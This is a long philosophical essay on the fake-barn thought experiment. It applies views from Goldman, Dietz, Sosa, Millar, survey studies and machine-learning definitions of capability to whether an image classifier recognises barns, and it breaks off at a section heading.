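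Rare façades show how the views differ. Suppose there is one façade for every 1,000 barns. A walker whose phone labels 20 buildings a year will meet a façade about once in 50 years, and has no reason to think about them. A government office that pays a grant for each barn, and uses the same software to check 50,000 photographs, will pay for about 50 façades. On the second view, the walker can truly say that the software recognised the barn in front of her, and an auditor in the office, looking at the same photograph, can truly say that it did not.

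Someone who holds the first view can reply that how serious a mistake would be affects whether people should rely on a label, not whether the camera recognised the barn. The walker and the auditor could agree about what the camera did and disagree only about whether it is good enough. This reply seems right about many disputes between users and engineers, but the first view still lacks a threshold, so it doesn't settle whether the camera recognises a barn when façades are rare.

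The past frequency of fakes is a poor guide to which ones matter when someone is trying to fool the system. If the office announces that a camera will check claims, somebody may respond by building a façade in a county that has never had one. He can also try several designs and use whichever one the camera accepts. On either view, the relevant alternatives would then include any façade a dishonest claimant could afford to build, even if nobody has built one like it yet.

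Goldman's preferred version is more useful in practice because it suggests how to deal with the vagueness. "The camera recognises barns among silos, cowsheds and houses" is a definite claim, and adding painted boards to the list makes it a stronger one. Engineers can test both claims without first settling what "recognise" means in general.

### Does recognising something require knowing what it is?

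Dietz links Goldman's verdict about knowledge to the argument's claim about recognition. She observes that it sounds contradictory to say that John recognises that Pluto is a dog but doesn't know that he is. If it is contradictory, and Henry doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, then he doesn't recognise that it is a barn either.

Dietz argues separately that recognising an individual requires knowledge. In her Cage Game, Maria must pick out her husband from four men in dimly lit cages, all of similar height, weight and appearance. She sees nothing that helps, but on an irrational hunch she comes to believe, correctly, that he is in cage two. Dietz thinks it would be a stretch to say that Maria recognised him, so a true belief about who someone is isn't enough for recognition.

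Dietz then changes the story to give Maria a good reason for her belief, in case that was all her hunch lacked. Her husband is wearing a cream shirt, but a trick of the light makes it look the shade of pink that fills his wardrobe. None of the other men's shirts look pink, so Maria confidently points to cage two. Her belief is now justified as well as true, but Dietz still finds it deeply wrong to say that she recognised him. Dietz concludes that justified true belief isn't enough and that recognition plausibly requires knowledge.

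Neither version is much like Henry's situation. In the first, Maria guesses, and in the second she relies on a false appearance, because the shirt isn't pink. Henry doesn't guess, and the appearance he relies on is accurate, because he is looking at a real barn. In a closer parallel, Maria has never heard of the game and meets and greets her husband in good light while three perfect doubles of him sit in the next room. It's far from obvious that she fails to recognise him. Dietz's cases show that some kinds of luck are incompatible with recognition, but not whether the luck of not having met a nearby double is one of them.

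Dietz thinks knowledge isn't sufficient for recognition either. John sees a blurred figure in the distance, and a friend with better eyes tells him it's the man who served him pizza yesterday. John now knows who it is but still can't recognise him from there. Dietz tentatively proposes that the match has to come from recognition memory, which some psychologists treat as a distinct system. Similarly, a garage door that opens when it receives a radio code from the owner's car has identified the car without recognising it by its looks.

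Much of this also applies to systems that nobody wants to credit with beliefs. Suppose a face-matching camera plays the Cage Game, comparing each man with a stored picture of the husband. If the cages are so dark that the four scores differ only by random noise, the system will choose cage two one time in four, and sometimes that will be right. A system that gives weight to clothing might choose cage two because of the pink light. Both answers are correct, but each system would have given the same answer with a different man in the cage, as long as the noise, or the lighting and shirt, stayed the same. We can describe this failure using only what the system is shown and what it outputs. Goldman's general account of reliability is similar, since it requires incompatible states of the world to produce different responses. It would be hard to say what counts as justification for a camera, but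 the pink-light case was meant to show that adding justification doesn't help anyway.

The word "knowledge" is harder to apply to machines. Dietz relies on which statements about people sound right or wrong, and people already say that a phone recognises its owner's face without asking whether the phone knows anything. They may be speaking loosely. But if recognition strictly requires knowledge, and machines can't know things, then no camera recognises barns anywhere, and the façades give us no further reason to deny that this one does. For the argument to be interesting, "recognise" has to mean something a camera could do in ordinary farmland.

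Dietz also thinks that claims about recognising an individual depend on context. John notices a dog rolling in the grass outside a party for a canine film star. Inside, he sees the same dog and identifies it as the star, but doesn't realise that he saw it outside. John can truly say "I recognize that dog", and Maria, who is thinking of the dog on the grass, can truly say that he doesn't. This gives Goldman's second view some support, but only by analogy, because context in Dietz's example determines which earlier encounter matters, while Goldman is asking which fakes matter.

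### How many people share the verdict about Henry?

Goldman expects readers to withdraw the claim that Henry knows he is seeing a barn, and that expectation is the main evidence that nearby façades matter on a single occasion. But Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, suggest that even in the original case, the ordinary concept of knowledge perhaps never supported a stable verdict that Henry doesn't know.

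Many readers will feel less sure that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn if the case changes slightly, even though he sees the same barn from the same road. The façades might all be across a river, on a road he was never going to take. A farmer might have directed him to this particular barn, so that he wouldn't have stopped for any other building. Or the district might have 400 barns and one façade.

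Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, tested a version of the fake-barn case on people in public places in New Jersey and New York City. Gerald, driving with his son, points out a cow and a house. A tornado has destroyed most buildings in the area, and the townspeople have put up house façades for the tourists, but the house he points at is real. Some participants read that Gerald hadn't yet come across a façade, and others that he had already come across many. Each participant then rated, from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"), either whether Gerald knows he saw a house or, as a control, whether he knows he saw a cow.

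Of 234 participants, 169 passed the comprehension questions. When Gerald hadn't met a façade, the average rating of his knowledge was 5.05 for the cow and 4.11 for the house. When he had met many, the averages were 5.19 and 4.51. The number of façades he had met made no detectable difference. Participants were somewhat less willing to attribute knowledge of the house to him, but the averages stayed above the midpoint of 3, though Colaço and colleagues warn that the midpoint of such a scale is hard to interpret. Participants over 30 gave the house an average of 3.64, while younger participants gave it 4.89.

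The age difference probably isn't real. *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation* (Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm, 2021) analysed 348 answers from an online panel about the version in which Gerald has already encountered many façades. Of these respondents, 65.8% said he knows he saw a house, and the figure was the same above and below the median age of 35. Women said this more often than men (72.2% to 59.8%). Adding a picture of the scene helped people understand the story but didn't significantly change their verdict.

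Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015) replaced the buildings with animals in *Knowledge and Luck*. Darrel, an ecologist, looks through his binoculars and records a red speckled ground squirrel. In the first version, he is looking at a squirrel and nothing threatens his identification. In the second, he is looking at a squirrel, but prairie dogs with the same red markings have invaded the area. In the third, he is looking at one of the prairie dogs. Participants chose whether he "knows" or "only believes" that there is a squirrel there. The share who chose "knows" was 81% in the first version, 67% in the second and 16% in the third.

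The paper's conclusion that look-alikes make no significant difference as long as the person is looking at the real thing comes from an experiment with only 135 participants. If the three groups were equal in size, the gap between 81% and 67% is compatible with anything from no real difference to one of about 30 percentage points. A later experiment in the same paper had 813 participants and again found no significant difference (90% against 83%), but it tells us little about look-alikes because the threat was a pickpocket who failed to steal a diamond.

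Hall, Schmidt, Wagge and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the first experiment in a modified form, with 4,724 participants in 19 regions of the world and three stories. This time, participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases than in the cases of lucky true belief. The squirrel story produced the smallest effect, about as large as in the original experiment. So the 14-point gap that Turri and colleagues treated as no difference is probably real but modest. Look-alikes do make people less willing to attribute knowledge, but the effect is much weaker than Goldman's discussion suggests.

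### What the surveys can settle

Surveys of the general public count against Goldman's prediction about what people would say. They also bear on his assumption that speakers take unusual alternatives seriously when something about the circumstances of the person they are judging calls attention to them. Every one of these stories calls attention to the fakes, yet about two thirds of readers in the surveys by Bergenholtz and by Turri still say that the person knows. Those readers may think the fakes are irrelevant because Gerald isn't looking at one, or they may not think that knowing requires ruling them out.

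It's also possible that some of them mean something else by "know". Bergenholtz and colleagues asked 225 of their participants whether Gerald knows that he saw *more than one* real house, and 29.3% said yes. The researchers intended that claim to be false, and suggest that many people count a person as knowing whatever seems true to him. A simpler explanation for some of the answers is that the tornado destroyed only "most" buildings, so a reader could reasonably suppose that Gerald had passed another house that survived.

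The way a story is presented also affects people's judgements. In experiments published in 2013, Turri split other stories about lucky true belief into three stages, and lay readers then tended to say, as philosophers do, that the character lacked knowledge. The stages may have helped readers see this, or pushed them towards that answer, and we can't tell which from the figures alone.

Surveys can't settle the philosophical question either. The majority could be wrong about Gerald if circumstances fix which alternatives are relevant, and some disagreement is to be expected if the speaker's context helps to fix them. Philosophers themselves aren't unanimous. William Lycan has argued that the man in Goldman's story does know, and Colaço and colleagues knew of no study showing that most philosophers think otherwise. The surveys matter even less for the camera, because participants judged whether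 people knew things, and their answers don't affect how well a camera can tell a barn from a façade.

In *Knowledge attributions in iterated fake barn cases*, Turri (2017) ran the experiment that most closely matches the classifier's case, to answer philosophers who expected repeated mistakes to change people's minds about whether someone knows. The person in these stories meets several fakes and misidentifies them all before correctly identifying a genuine object, much as the classifier calls several façades barns before it reaches a real one. People still tended to say that the person knows. Turri also found signs that the presence of fakes could keep the earlier errors from lowering people's opinion of the person, and evidence that people base judgements of knowledge on judgements of ability. They may blame the errors on the fakes and still think the person is good at identifying the real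 thing.

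## Whether nearby fakes remove a capacity or only block its use

Turri's participants tended not to count the man's earlier mistakes against him. The argument against the classifier, by contrast, is that its failure among façades shows it doesn't recognise barns "here or anywhere". That follows only if the failure is evidence about the classifier itself, and not only about the district it is in.

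### Ability, opportunity and masking

People sometimes lose an ability to recognise things. Millar (2000), in *The Scope of Perceptual Knowledge*, mentions that as a student he learned to identify some sixty varieties of potato by the look of their plants, but could no longer do it when he wrote the essay. Going back to the potato fields presumably wouldn't have helped him without more training, because the change was in him.

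Someone can also have an ability but no opportunity to use it, like a tennis player without a court. A barn classifier on a ship has no barns to label, so its record at sea is not evidence of whether it can recognise them.

Sometimes the ability and the opportunity are both present, but something else interferes. Philosophers call this masking. A drinking glass in bubble wrap doesn't break when someone drops it, but it is still fragile and would break without the wrapping. Fog can mask a classifier's ability to recognise a barn in the same way. The barn is there and the system is working, but the fog hides the barn from the camera. When the fog lifts, the system labels the barn correctly again without any retraining.

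Façades don't act as a mask. When the camera points at a real barn, the façades down the road don't affect the light, the picture or the label. When it points at a façade, there is no barn, so the classifier has no more opportunity to recognise one than it had at sea, though it now gives a wrong answer. Philosophers who agree about the fog and the ship disagree about the remaining case, where a real barn stands among façades and the classifier labels it correctly.

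### Sosa's seat, shape and situation

Ernest Sosa treats knowledge as a kind of successful performance. He calls a belief "apt" if it is true because of the believer's competence, as when an archer hits the target through skill and not a lucky gust. *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* describes the three parts of a complete competence in Sosa's book *Judgment and Agency*. The seat is the innermost skill, the shape is the person's overall condition at the time, and the situation is the surroundings needed to exercise the skill. A good driver still has the seat of her competence when she is asleep, but she is in bad shape when drunk and in a bad situation on black ice. For a classifier, the seat would be the weights, the shape would be the condition of the hardware, and the situation would include daylight and a clear view.

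Sosa (2010), in *Replies to My Critics*, holds that a man looking at a real barn among façades knows that it is a barn. His belief is apt, and Sosa calls this animal knowledge. The man lacks reflective knowledge, which would require him to know that he knows, because he could too easily have stood in front of a façade and thought he knew that it was a barn. On this view, people who deny that the man knows are right that he lacks something, but he lacks reflective knowledge, not animal knowledge.

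A system's confidence score roughly corresponds to this second level. The system labelled the real barn correctly, but softmax gave the barn and the façade almost the same probability, so the system has no good way to check whether that label is right.

Sosa supports his verdict with a case about colour. A hidden joker controls both a surface and the light on it. He can show a red surface in white light or a white surface in red light, and the perceiver can't tell the two apart. Sosa says that when the light is white, the perceiver knows the surface is red, even if the joker could easily have chosen the other arrangement, because colour vision requires good light and the perceiver has it. In the barn case, Sosa gives the same role to the "backsides normally attached to the façades". The man's barn has its back, so the man has the complete competence to identify it.

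One objection is that driving a mile down the road shouldn't change what a person can do. Henry has the same eyes, memory and training on both sides of the district boundary. Sosa imagines a critic raising a similar question about why the joker's control of the light doesn't destroy the perceiver's competence. He answers that a person can have the inner competence for seeing colours without being able to tell whether the light is good. Only the complete competence depends on the surroundings, just as a skilled driver can be unable to stop safely on ice.

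This reply works, but it has an odd consequence. For Sosa, whether Henry has the complete competence depends on the building in view, not on the district. He has it when he looks at a barn, lacks it when he looks at the façade next door, and has it again at the following barn.

A more serious worry is that a barn's having a back isn't much like its being in good light. Goldman treats the light as part of the relation between object and observer, whereas having a back is a property of the object itself and close to what Henry is supposed to find out. A smoke alarm that sounds all day is right whenever there is a fire, but nobody would list "there is a fire" among the conditions it needs to detect fires.

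Sosa could reply that he means normal conditions, in which barn fronts have barns behind them and houses aren't on fire. Henry can also tell barns from silos, while the alarm can't distinguish anything. This reply seems right about Henry in most places. It's less convincing in a district with three façades for every barn, where it is hard to say that barn fronts normally have barns behind them, unless "normally" refers to conditions elsewhere.

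A belief is safe if the person couldn't easily have been wrong while relying on the same basis. Some philosophers want knowledge to require safety as well as competence, but Pino (2025), in *Competencia, Seguridad y Situación en el Fiabilismo de Virtudes*, argues that views like Sosa's already include safety in the notion of competence. Henry could easily have been wrong, so if competence includes safety, it is difficult to see how his belief could manifest a competence, unless safety too concerns only the building in front of him. Sosa avoids this difficulty in his text by allowing that a belief can be apt without being safe.

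### Millar's favourable environment

Millar brings the environment into the account at a different point. In his 2000 essay, someone can tell by looking that a thing is an apple only if it has a look that is "(nearly enough) distinctive" of apples, meaning that most things with that look are apples. It doesn't matter whether most apples have that look. People could still recognise ordinary apples even if one variety looked so odd that nobody recognised it.

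Millar's condition is easy to apply to barns, though the essay doesn't discuss them. In ordinary farmland, everything that looks like a barn is a barn. In the district with 100 barns and 300 façades, only 25% of the things that look like barns are barns, so the look isn't distinctive of barns, and nobody there can tell by looking that a building is a barn, even when it is one. With one façade for every 1,000 barns, the proportion is 99.9%, and the condition is easily met. The essay doesn't specify the area over which to count, so the earlier difficulty about districts, counties and countries applies here too.

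Millar distinguishes telling that something is an apple from the simpler capacity to respond in a distinctive way to things that look like apples. On his account, the simpler capacity stays the same from place to place. His example of a discriminative capacity is a pigeon that has learned to peck when it sees a photographic slide of a tree, without having any idea what such a slide is. A barn classifier has a similar capacity for buildings that look like barns, and keeps it in every district. Whether using this capacity is also a way of telling that something is a barn depends on what else in the district looks like a barn.

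Millar developed the view in his book *Knowing by Perceiving* (2019). Byrne (2021) tests the book's account in a review, *Knowing By Perceiving, by Alan Millar*, using bars of soap made to look like lemons. A shopper can know by looking that something is a lemon if she is in a favourable environment, where only lemons look like that. The environment has to be favourable, just as the light has to be good, but she doesn't have to know that there are no soap lemons around. If she did, she would first have to find that out by recognising other things, and to recognise those she would need to know that there were no fakes of them either.

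Millar also holds that one exercises an ability only by succeeding. For him, success means recognition, which is a kind of knowledge and requires more than saying "barn" in front of a barn. So Millar, unlike Sosa, thinks that Henry doesn't exercise his ability to recognise barns when he is among façades, even if he is looking at the real one.

A driver among barn façades probably keeps his ability to recognise barns, though he cannot use it until he leaves. By Byrne's account, Millar would credit a novice birdwatcher with a general ability to recognise robins even if she could recognise them only when they posed exactly as in the field guide. Her ability would fail in many circumstances, so failing among façades does not show that the driver has lost his.

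Lacking the ability is harder to define. Millar describes an apprentice gardener who looks at a rose and correctly takes it for one, though he might easily have made the same judgement about a peony. In Millar's view, the apprentice has no general ability to recognise roses. But one could also describe him as a competent judge of roses who is unlucky enough to work in a garden with peonies. We don't say that, presumably because peonies are common where people grow roses, while barn façades are rare where people build barns. So whether someone lacks the ability or is just in the wrong place depends on what we take to be the usual place.

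Byrne suggests that the apprentice lacks a general ability to *judge correctly*, from their look, that things are roses, because he could easily have made a mistake. This has the advantage of explaining recognition by something simpler. But it seems to imply that Henry loses the ability when he enters the district, since he too could easily make a mistake there. The complaint about driving a mile would then apply in full, because Byrne's short proposal doesn't include an inner competence that Henry could keep.

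### What Millar means by "recognition"

Dietz thinks the central term in Millar's account is unclear. She is criticising a 2011 paper in which Millar says that seeing that there are tomatoes in a basket involves recognising tomatoes as tomatoes and baskets as baskets. Dietz points out that the phrase "recognising tomatoes as tomatoes" is somewhat artificial, and she tries two ways of putting it into ordinary English.

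On one reading, recognition means recognising *that* something is a tomato. But this is more or less coming to know that it is a tomato, so Millar would be explaining one piece of knowledge by other pieces of knowledge. Dietz allows that this may be defensible, but thinks he should then say so directly, without bringing in recognition. On the other reading, recognition means recognising an object, and she finds the claim "radically implausible". Alan can see that one strange thing is next to another without recognising either. He can also see that there are no rats in front of him, which doesn't require him to recognise any object.

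The objection about strange objects is convincing, so Millar's defenders should choose the other reading and accept that recognition is a way of coming to know. It then remains to ask whether the account explains anything. In a passage Byrne quotes from his book, Millar replies to a similar charge that the ability is not "something, we know not what", because one can specify it by the type of fact, the sense and the appearance involved. He adds that we know how to test whether people have such abilities. Byrne thinks this is fair, but still wonders how much it explains about perceptual knowledge, since for Millar recognising a robin and exercising the ability to recognise robins are the same thing.

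The objection matters less for a camera than for people. The 2000 version requires only that the system respond to a certain look and that most things with that look in its environment be barns. An engineer can check both conditions without first defining recognition.

### The same weights, the same capacity

On a third view, a capacity depends only on what is inside the system. The weights are the same in both districts, so the system has the same capacity in both, and the number of façades is a fact only about the countryside. This view fits how people usually talk about skills, and it easily handles the complaint about driving a mile.

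An ability can't be tested unless its conditions are specified. Suppose a company supplies a vision model and says that it recognises barns. The model labels most barns correctly from the road in daylight, but hardly any at night. It may also do badly at noon if the customer's software swaps the red and blue values of each pixel. Nobody can say which of these results measures the capacity unless the company says under what conditions the model should work. Working under some conditions or other isn't enough, because a program that outputs "barn" for every picture makes no mistakes in a place that contains only barns.

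The natural reply is to put the conditions into the description of the capacity and leave the capacity itself inside the system. A door key does not change when the landlord replaces the lock. It no longer opens the door, but it can still open locks of the old pattern. Similarly, the classifier can have the capacity to label barns correctly in daylight, from the road, where barn fronts have barns behind them, and it has this capacity even when it is surrounded by façades. *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* defends a similar view of Sosa's competences, treating them as sensitive to context yet intrinsic to the person.

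This reply makes the internal view testable but less distinctive, because Sosa and Millar could both agree that the weights give the system this conditional capacity. They disagree about whether the system exercises a capacity to recognise *barns* when the condition about barn fronts doesn't hold.

| View | The driver labels the real barn among façades | When he leaves the district |
|---|---|---|
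| Sosa | He exercises a complete competence | His inner competence is the same as before |
| Millar | He does not exercise his ability | He can exercise it again |
| Purely internal | He exercises the same capacity as at home | Nothing about the capacity changes |

All three views allow that the driver recognises barns at home. None of them supports the inference that a system which fails among façades cannot recognise barns anywhere, so the last line of the argument would need some other defence. That line could still be true of a particular system, such as the classifier that responds to anything red beside a gravel track, which would fail even if the country had no façades.

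### What it is for a model to have a capability

Researchers who study AI models face the same question when they ask what a model can do. Some recent definitions put the conditions in explicitly. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability relative to a model M, a distribution Q of queries and a distribution P of prompts, meaning the wordings in which the queries arrive. With m as the score on one query, the capability is present if

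$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \geq \tau$$

where τ is a baseline that the average score must clearly exceed. Small changes of wording must not upset the result. The definition is meant for language models, but a photograph of a building can serve as a query too. Since Q is part of the definition, a capability can appear or disappear when the queries change and the model doesn't.

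*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, called slices. It warns against inferring a lack of capability from one failed item, because the failure may be due to chance or an ambiguous question. By this standard, one mislabelled façade shows very little. If the classifier mislabels 285 façades out of 300, the stable pattern shows a real failure, but only on the slice that contains façades.

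Neither definition rules out a model scoring well for the wrong reason. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine an expert called Kevin who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries and gets nearly all of them right. But he may have seen the same vases before, with their labels, and memorised the answers. Or he may be sorting them by how worn they are, in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. In either case, his score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries.

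Kevin may also do badly despite having the ability, for instance if the room is dark or he is distracted. An account of capabilities must therefore allow for failures that don't count against a model and successes that don't count in its favour. Harding and Sharadin borrow an old idea from the philosophy of action, that being able to do something means succeeding if one tries. They first fix a way c of measuring a task φ. Their analysis, slightly reworded, is then as follows.

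> A model M is able to φ, as measured by c, if and only if there is at least one set of background conditions B in which, reliably across the queries for φ, M succeeds in φ-ing if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at φ-ing.

Queries are the cases M has to deal with, such as Kevin's vases. Background conditions are the circumstances in which M deals with them, such as the lighting, the time allowed and whether Kevin may pick the vases up. For a language model, background conditions include the wording of the prompt.

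Harding and Sharadin say that M "tries" when its output is best explained in this way, but they don't mean that it wants anything. Under their proposed behavioural test, the output should change when someone alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model told to reply "57" to everything also gets 23 + 34 right, but its answer won't change with the numbers, so by this test it isn't trying to add.

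An evaluator runs many queries on the model under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail this test, and checks how often the rest are right. The model has the ability if it is reliable under at least one set of conditions.

### One classifier in two districts

Suppose a classifier must say whether a building is a barn from one photograph taken from the road. A farmland district has 100 barns and 300 other buildings, such as silos and houses. The classifier labels 95 of the barns and 9 of the other buildings "barn", so it is right about 386 of the 400 buildings (95 + 291), or 96.5%. A second district has 100 barns and 300 barn façades. There the classifier labels 95 of the barns and 285 of the façades "barn", so it is right about 110 of the 400 (95 + 15), or 27.5%.

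Now suppose the classifier, with its weights unchanged, receives photographs of the second district taken from behind. A façade seen from behind is a sheet of board on props, and the classifier labels only 30 of the façades "barn", along with 95 of the real barns. It classifies 95 + 270 = 365 buildings correctly, or 91%.

| Queries | Background condition | Right, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Barns and farm buildings | Photograph from the road | 386 |
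| Barns and façades | Photograph from the road | 110 |
| Barns and façades | Photograph from behind | 365 |

The analysis requires only one set of background conditions in which the model is reliable. If 91% is reliable enough and the outputs pass the test for trying, the photographs from behind meet that requirement. The classifier can then tell barns from façades, and the view from the road only blocks its use of that ability, as the poor light does in Kevin's room. If it labelled barns and façades the same way from every angle, at every resolution and with any number of photographs, it would lack the ability, though it could still sort barns from silos.

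This is little help to an operator whose cameras are bolted to cars. Harding and Sharadin therefore also allow claims about a particular deployment. To assess these, one uses the queries the model will actually receive and holds fixed whatever the user can't change. With the camera fixed at the roadside, the classifier has the ability in the farmland district but not in the other. So whether the façades remove the ability or only block its use depends on where the camera stands and whether anyone can move it.

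This analysis treats the façades as queries, not background conditions. If the camera is fixed on one real barn and nobody asks it about anything else, nearby façades don't affect the result. Henry is in roughly this position before he meets his first façade, and the analysis so far gives no reason to deny that he can recognise barns or that he is doing so.

Nearby fakes still affect the result, however, through the test for trying. Harding and Sharadin say the test should consider only alterations that the model could actually encounter. In the farmland district, these include replacing a barn with a silo, and the classifier's label changes as it should. Repainting the barn shouldn't change the label, and it doesn't. In the district with façades, the alterations include replacing a barn with a façade, and then the label usually stays the same. The "barn" outputs therefore fail the test,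 and the protocol discards them before anyone checks whether they are right.

This result is awkward because 380 of the 400 outputs are "barn", which leaves only 20 by which to judge the classifier. In pure logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a system that never tried would count as able to do anything. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by warning that claims about ability are weak when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. It seems better to say that the classifier fails at the task than that it never attempted it. But the test does show what the classifier is doing. All 400 buildings in the second district have a barn *front*, so if the task is to say whether a building has one, the same 380 outputs are correct, which is 95%.

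A deployment can also mask an ability that a model has. Harding and Sharadin consider a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful output before it reaches the user. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the ability in that deployment, so the filter masks it. An operator would similarly mask the system's ability to label barns by stopping it from displaying the word "barn" anywhere in the second district, but the façades do not mask that ability.

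The verdict also depends on where we draw the line between the model and its background conditions, which Harding and Sharadin regard as largely a matter of convention. Users of a model like CLIP write its labels, so the label "a painted barn front" is part of the prompt and therefore a background condition. If adding that label makes the model's answers correct, the model could already tell barns from façades. *The Master Key Hypothesis* would call this capability latent, because prompting can bring it out, rather than absent, which would mean the model needs training to acquire it.

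The classifier with four fixed labels has no prompt to change. Its designers would have to retrain the final step, and Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a different model. If a little retraining is enough for the new model to tell façades from barns, they take that as indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. So two systems could have the same encoder and register the missing back of a façade equally well, while one counts as able to tell façades from barns and the other as only probably able.

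## Abilities that depend on the particular object

Sosa and Millar disagreed about whether a driver's surroundings, such as barn façades down the road, can stop him from using his ability to recognise barns. Philosophers also disagree about whether an ability to recognise an object can depend on that particular object. Suppose the camera in Maria's garage opens the door for the repainted copy of her Thunderbird. On one description, the camera has an ability to recognise Maria's car and has just misapplied it. On another, it can only recognise things that look like her car, and has just done so correctly.

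An ability is object-dependent if the actual object, and not only how things look, helps determine which ability it is or whether it is exercised successfully. This could mean any of three things.

1. Success needs the object. Nobody can recognise Maria's car when it is in another town, however good the copy in front of them.
2. The perceptual state depends on the object. If the copy replaces the car, the perceiver is in a different state, even if he can't notice any difference.
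3. The object makes the ability the one it is. Being able to recognise Maria's car and being able to recognise the copy are two abilities, even if they work in exactly the same way inside.

Recognising a particular object successfully requires that object. Hardly anyone would dispute this, since it follows from what "recognise" means, but it doesn't establish the other two claims. A tennis player, for example, needs a court to serve but has the same skill when she is away from one.

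### Evans on recognising an individual

Much of the philosophical work on object dependence is about thoughts. *Singular Representation* (Openshaw, 2018) contrasts two thoughts that Alice might have about cats. She might look at a cat called Leonard and think that he is hungry, or she might think about the first cat born at sea, whichever cat that was. She could have had the second thought even if that particular cat had never existed, but it seems that she could not have had the first if Leonard had never existed.

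Gareth Evans asked what connects a thought like this to Leonard rather than to some other cat that looks just like him. According to Grush's *Understanding Evans* (2018), Evans held that such a thought needs a causal link to its object, but that the thinker must also be able to distinguish the object from all other things. Evans called this second requirement Russell's Principle. People can meet it by perceiving the object now, by being able to recognise it if they come across it, or by knowing facts that are true of it alone. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans rejected the view that the causal link is enough, which he called the photograph model of mental representation. A photograph is of Judy, and not of her twin Trudy, because Judy was in front of the lens, even if the print would have looked the same either way.

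For Evans, being able to recognise an individual is one of the things that let someone think about it. Maria can think about her car while she is at work partly because she would recognise it if she saw it.

Duplicates cause less trouble for someone who is looking at the object, because she can usually find out where it is, and no duplicate can be in the same place. The philosopher John Campbell tested this idea with two identical tomatoes and an angled mirror that makes one appear to be where the other is. Campbell argued that Evans would have to deny that the viewer can think about the tomato she sees, since she is wrong about its location. Grush replies that Evans requires only that she be able to discover the location, not that she get it right at a glance. She could presumably reach out, touch the mirror and work out what had happened.

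Recognising an object by its looks after an absence offers no such protection. Suppose an exact copy of Maria's car is in a showroom in Osaka. Taken literally, "all other things" includes the copy, so Maria couldn't recognise her own car in the way the principle requires, which is hard to believe. A natural repair is to count only the cars in the places where she would look for hers, but then we again have to decide how large an area to count. Openshaw's own account doesn't mention an area. He proposes that a representation "locks on" to an object through links that let the thinker reliably form true beliefs about it. The car in Osaka wouldn't disturb Maria's links to her own, but a copy next door probably would.

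Evans also distinguished thought from language, taking Saul Kripke's work on proper names to show that a speaker can refer to someone by name without being able to think about that person. Similarly, the words "Maria's car" on a system's screen refer to Maria's car because of how people use those words. They would refer to it even if the system displayed them at random, so the label is not evidence that the system can pick out the car.

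### Perception and hallucination

Disjunctivists defend a version of the claim that the perceptual state depends on the object. Suppose Henry sees a barn on Monday and hallucinates one on Tuesday, and can't tell the two experiences apart by reflecting on them. Disjunctivists hold that the experiences are of different kinds, while many other philosophers hold that they are of the same kind and differ only in their causes. Disjunctivists are often naïve realists, who think that the barn itself is part of Monday's experience. There is no barn on Tuesday, so on this view Tuesday's experience must be of a different kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009), disjunctivists accept that a person may be unable to tell the two experiences apart, and most of them allow that the experiences have something in common.

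The theory's name comes from an argument J. M. Hinton made in 1967. He took "I seem to see a barn" to be equivalent to "I see a barn, or I'm having that illusion", a disjunction that leaves open which of the two is happening. He concluded that the sentence doesn't report an event that occurs on both days. Paul Snowdon found a gap in this argument. "A number which is either 2 or an odd prime" is also a disjunction, but it is equivalent to "a prime number", which names a single kind of thing. So Hinton could be right about the sentence even if Monday's and Tuesday's experiences were of the same kind.

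John McDowell became a disjunctivist to block the following argument about knowledge. Henry can't tell his hallucination from his perception, so whatever makes them different lies outside his point of view. Nothing outside his point of view can give him better grounds for a belief. So even when Henry is looking straight at a barn, his grounds for thinking one is there are no better than if he were hallucinating.

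McDowell rejects the opening step. When Henry sees the barn, the fact that a barn is there is apparent to him, so it isn't outside his point of view. When he hallucinates, it merely appears to him that a barn is there. On this view, perception is a capacity for knowing how things are, and in hallucination that capacity fails. It would be a mistake to treat the hallucination as the basic experience and perception as the same experience with a better cause.

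Critics reply that McDowell could have rejected the other step instead. Perhaps something outside Henry's point of view, such as the reliability of his eyesight, can improve his grounds, as Goldman argued in his later work on justification. Timothy Williamson agrees with McDowell that seeing that there is a barn is a distinctive state of mind that no hallucination can produce, but he thinks things can still appear the same way in seeing and hallucinating. Crispin Wright objects that a sceptic can grant everything McDowell says about Monday and still ask what entitles Henry to believe that he isn't hallucinating. McDowell answers that he never claimed to prove this, only to remove one support for scepticism.

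When Henry looks at a façade, he sees a real object, so he is not hallucinating. If it looks white, with two wide doors painted on it, it probably is. A naïve realist can therefore say that the façade is part of this experience, just as the barn was part of the earlier one. Whether Henry suffers an illusion depends on whether an experience can present something *as a barn*, or only presents colours and shapes that he then takes for a barn's.

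McDowell's version is easier to extend to replicas because it concerns facts. When Henry looks at a façade, it can't be apparent to him that it is a barn, since it isn't one, so he has a mere appearance that it is. But this doesn't settle whether, when he looks at a real barn with façades on either side, it is apparent to him that it is a barn.

Some philosophers hold that an experience represents the particular object seen, as the word "that" does when someone points and says "that is red". Seeing Judy and seeing her duplicate, Trudy, would then have different contents, because the first experience is accurate only if Judy is as she appears, and the second only if Trudy is. Concluding that the two experiences are different kinds of mental state requires the further assumption that such a difference in content makes a difference in kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,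 not everyone accepts this assumption, and naïve realists can allow that seeing two different objects is exactly alike for the viewer.

### Schellenberg's fallible capacities

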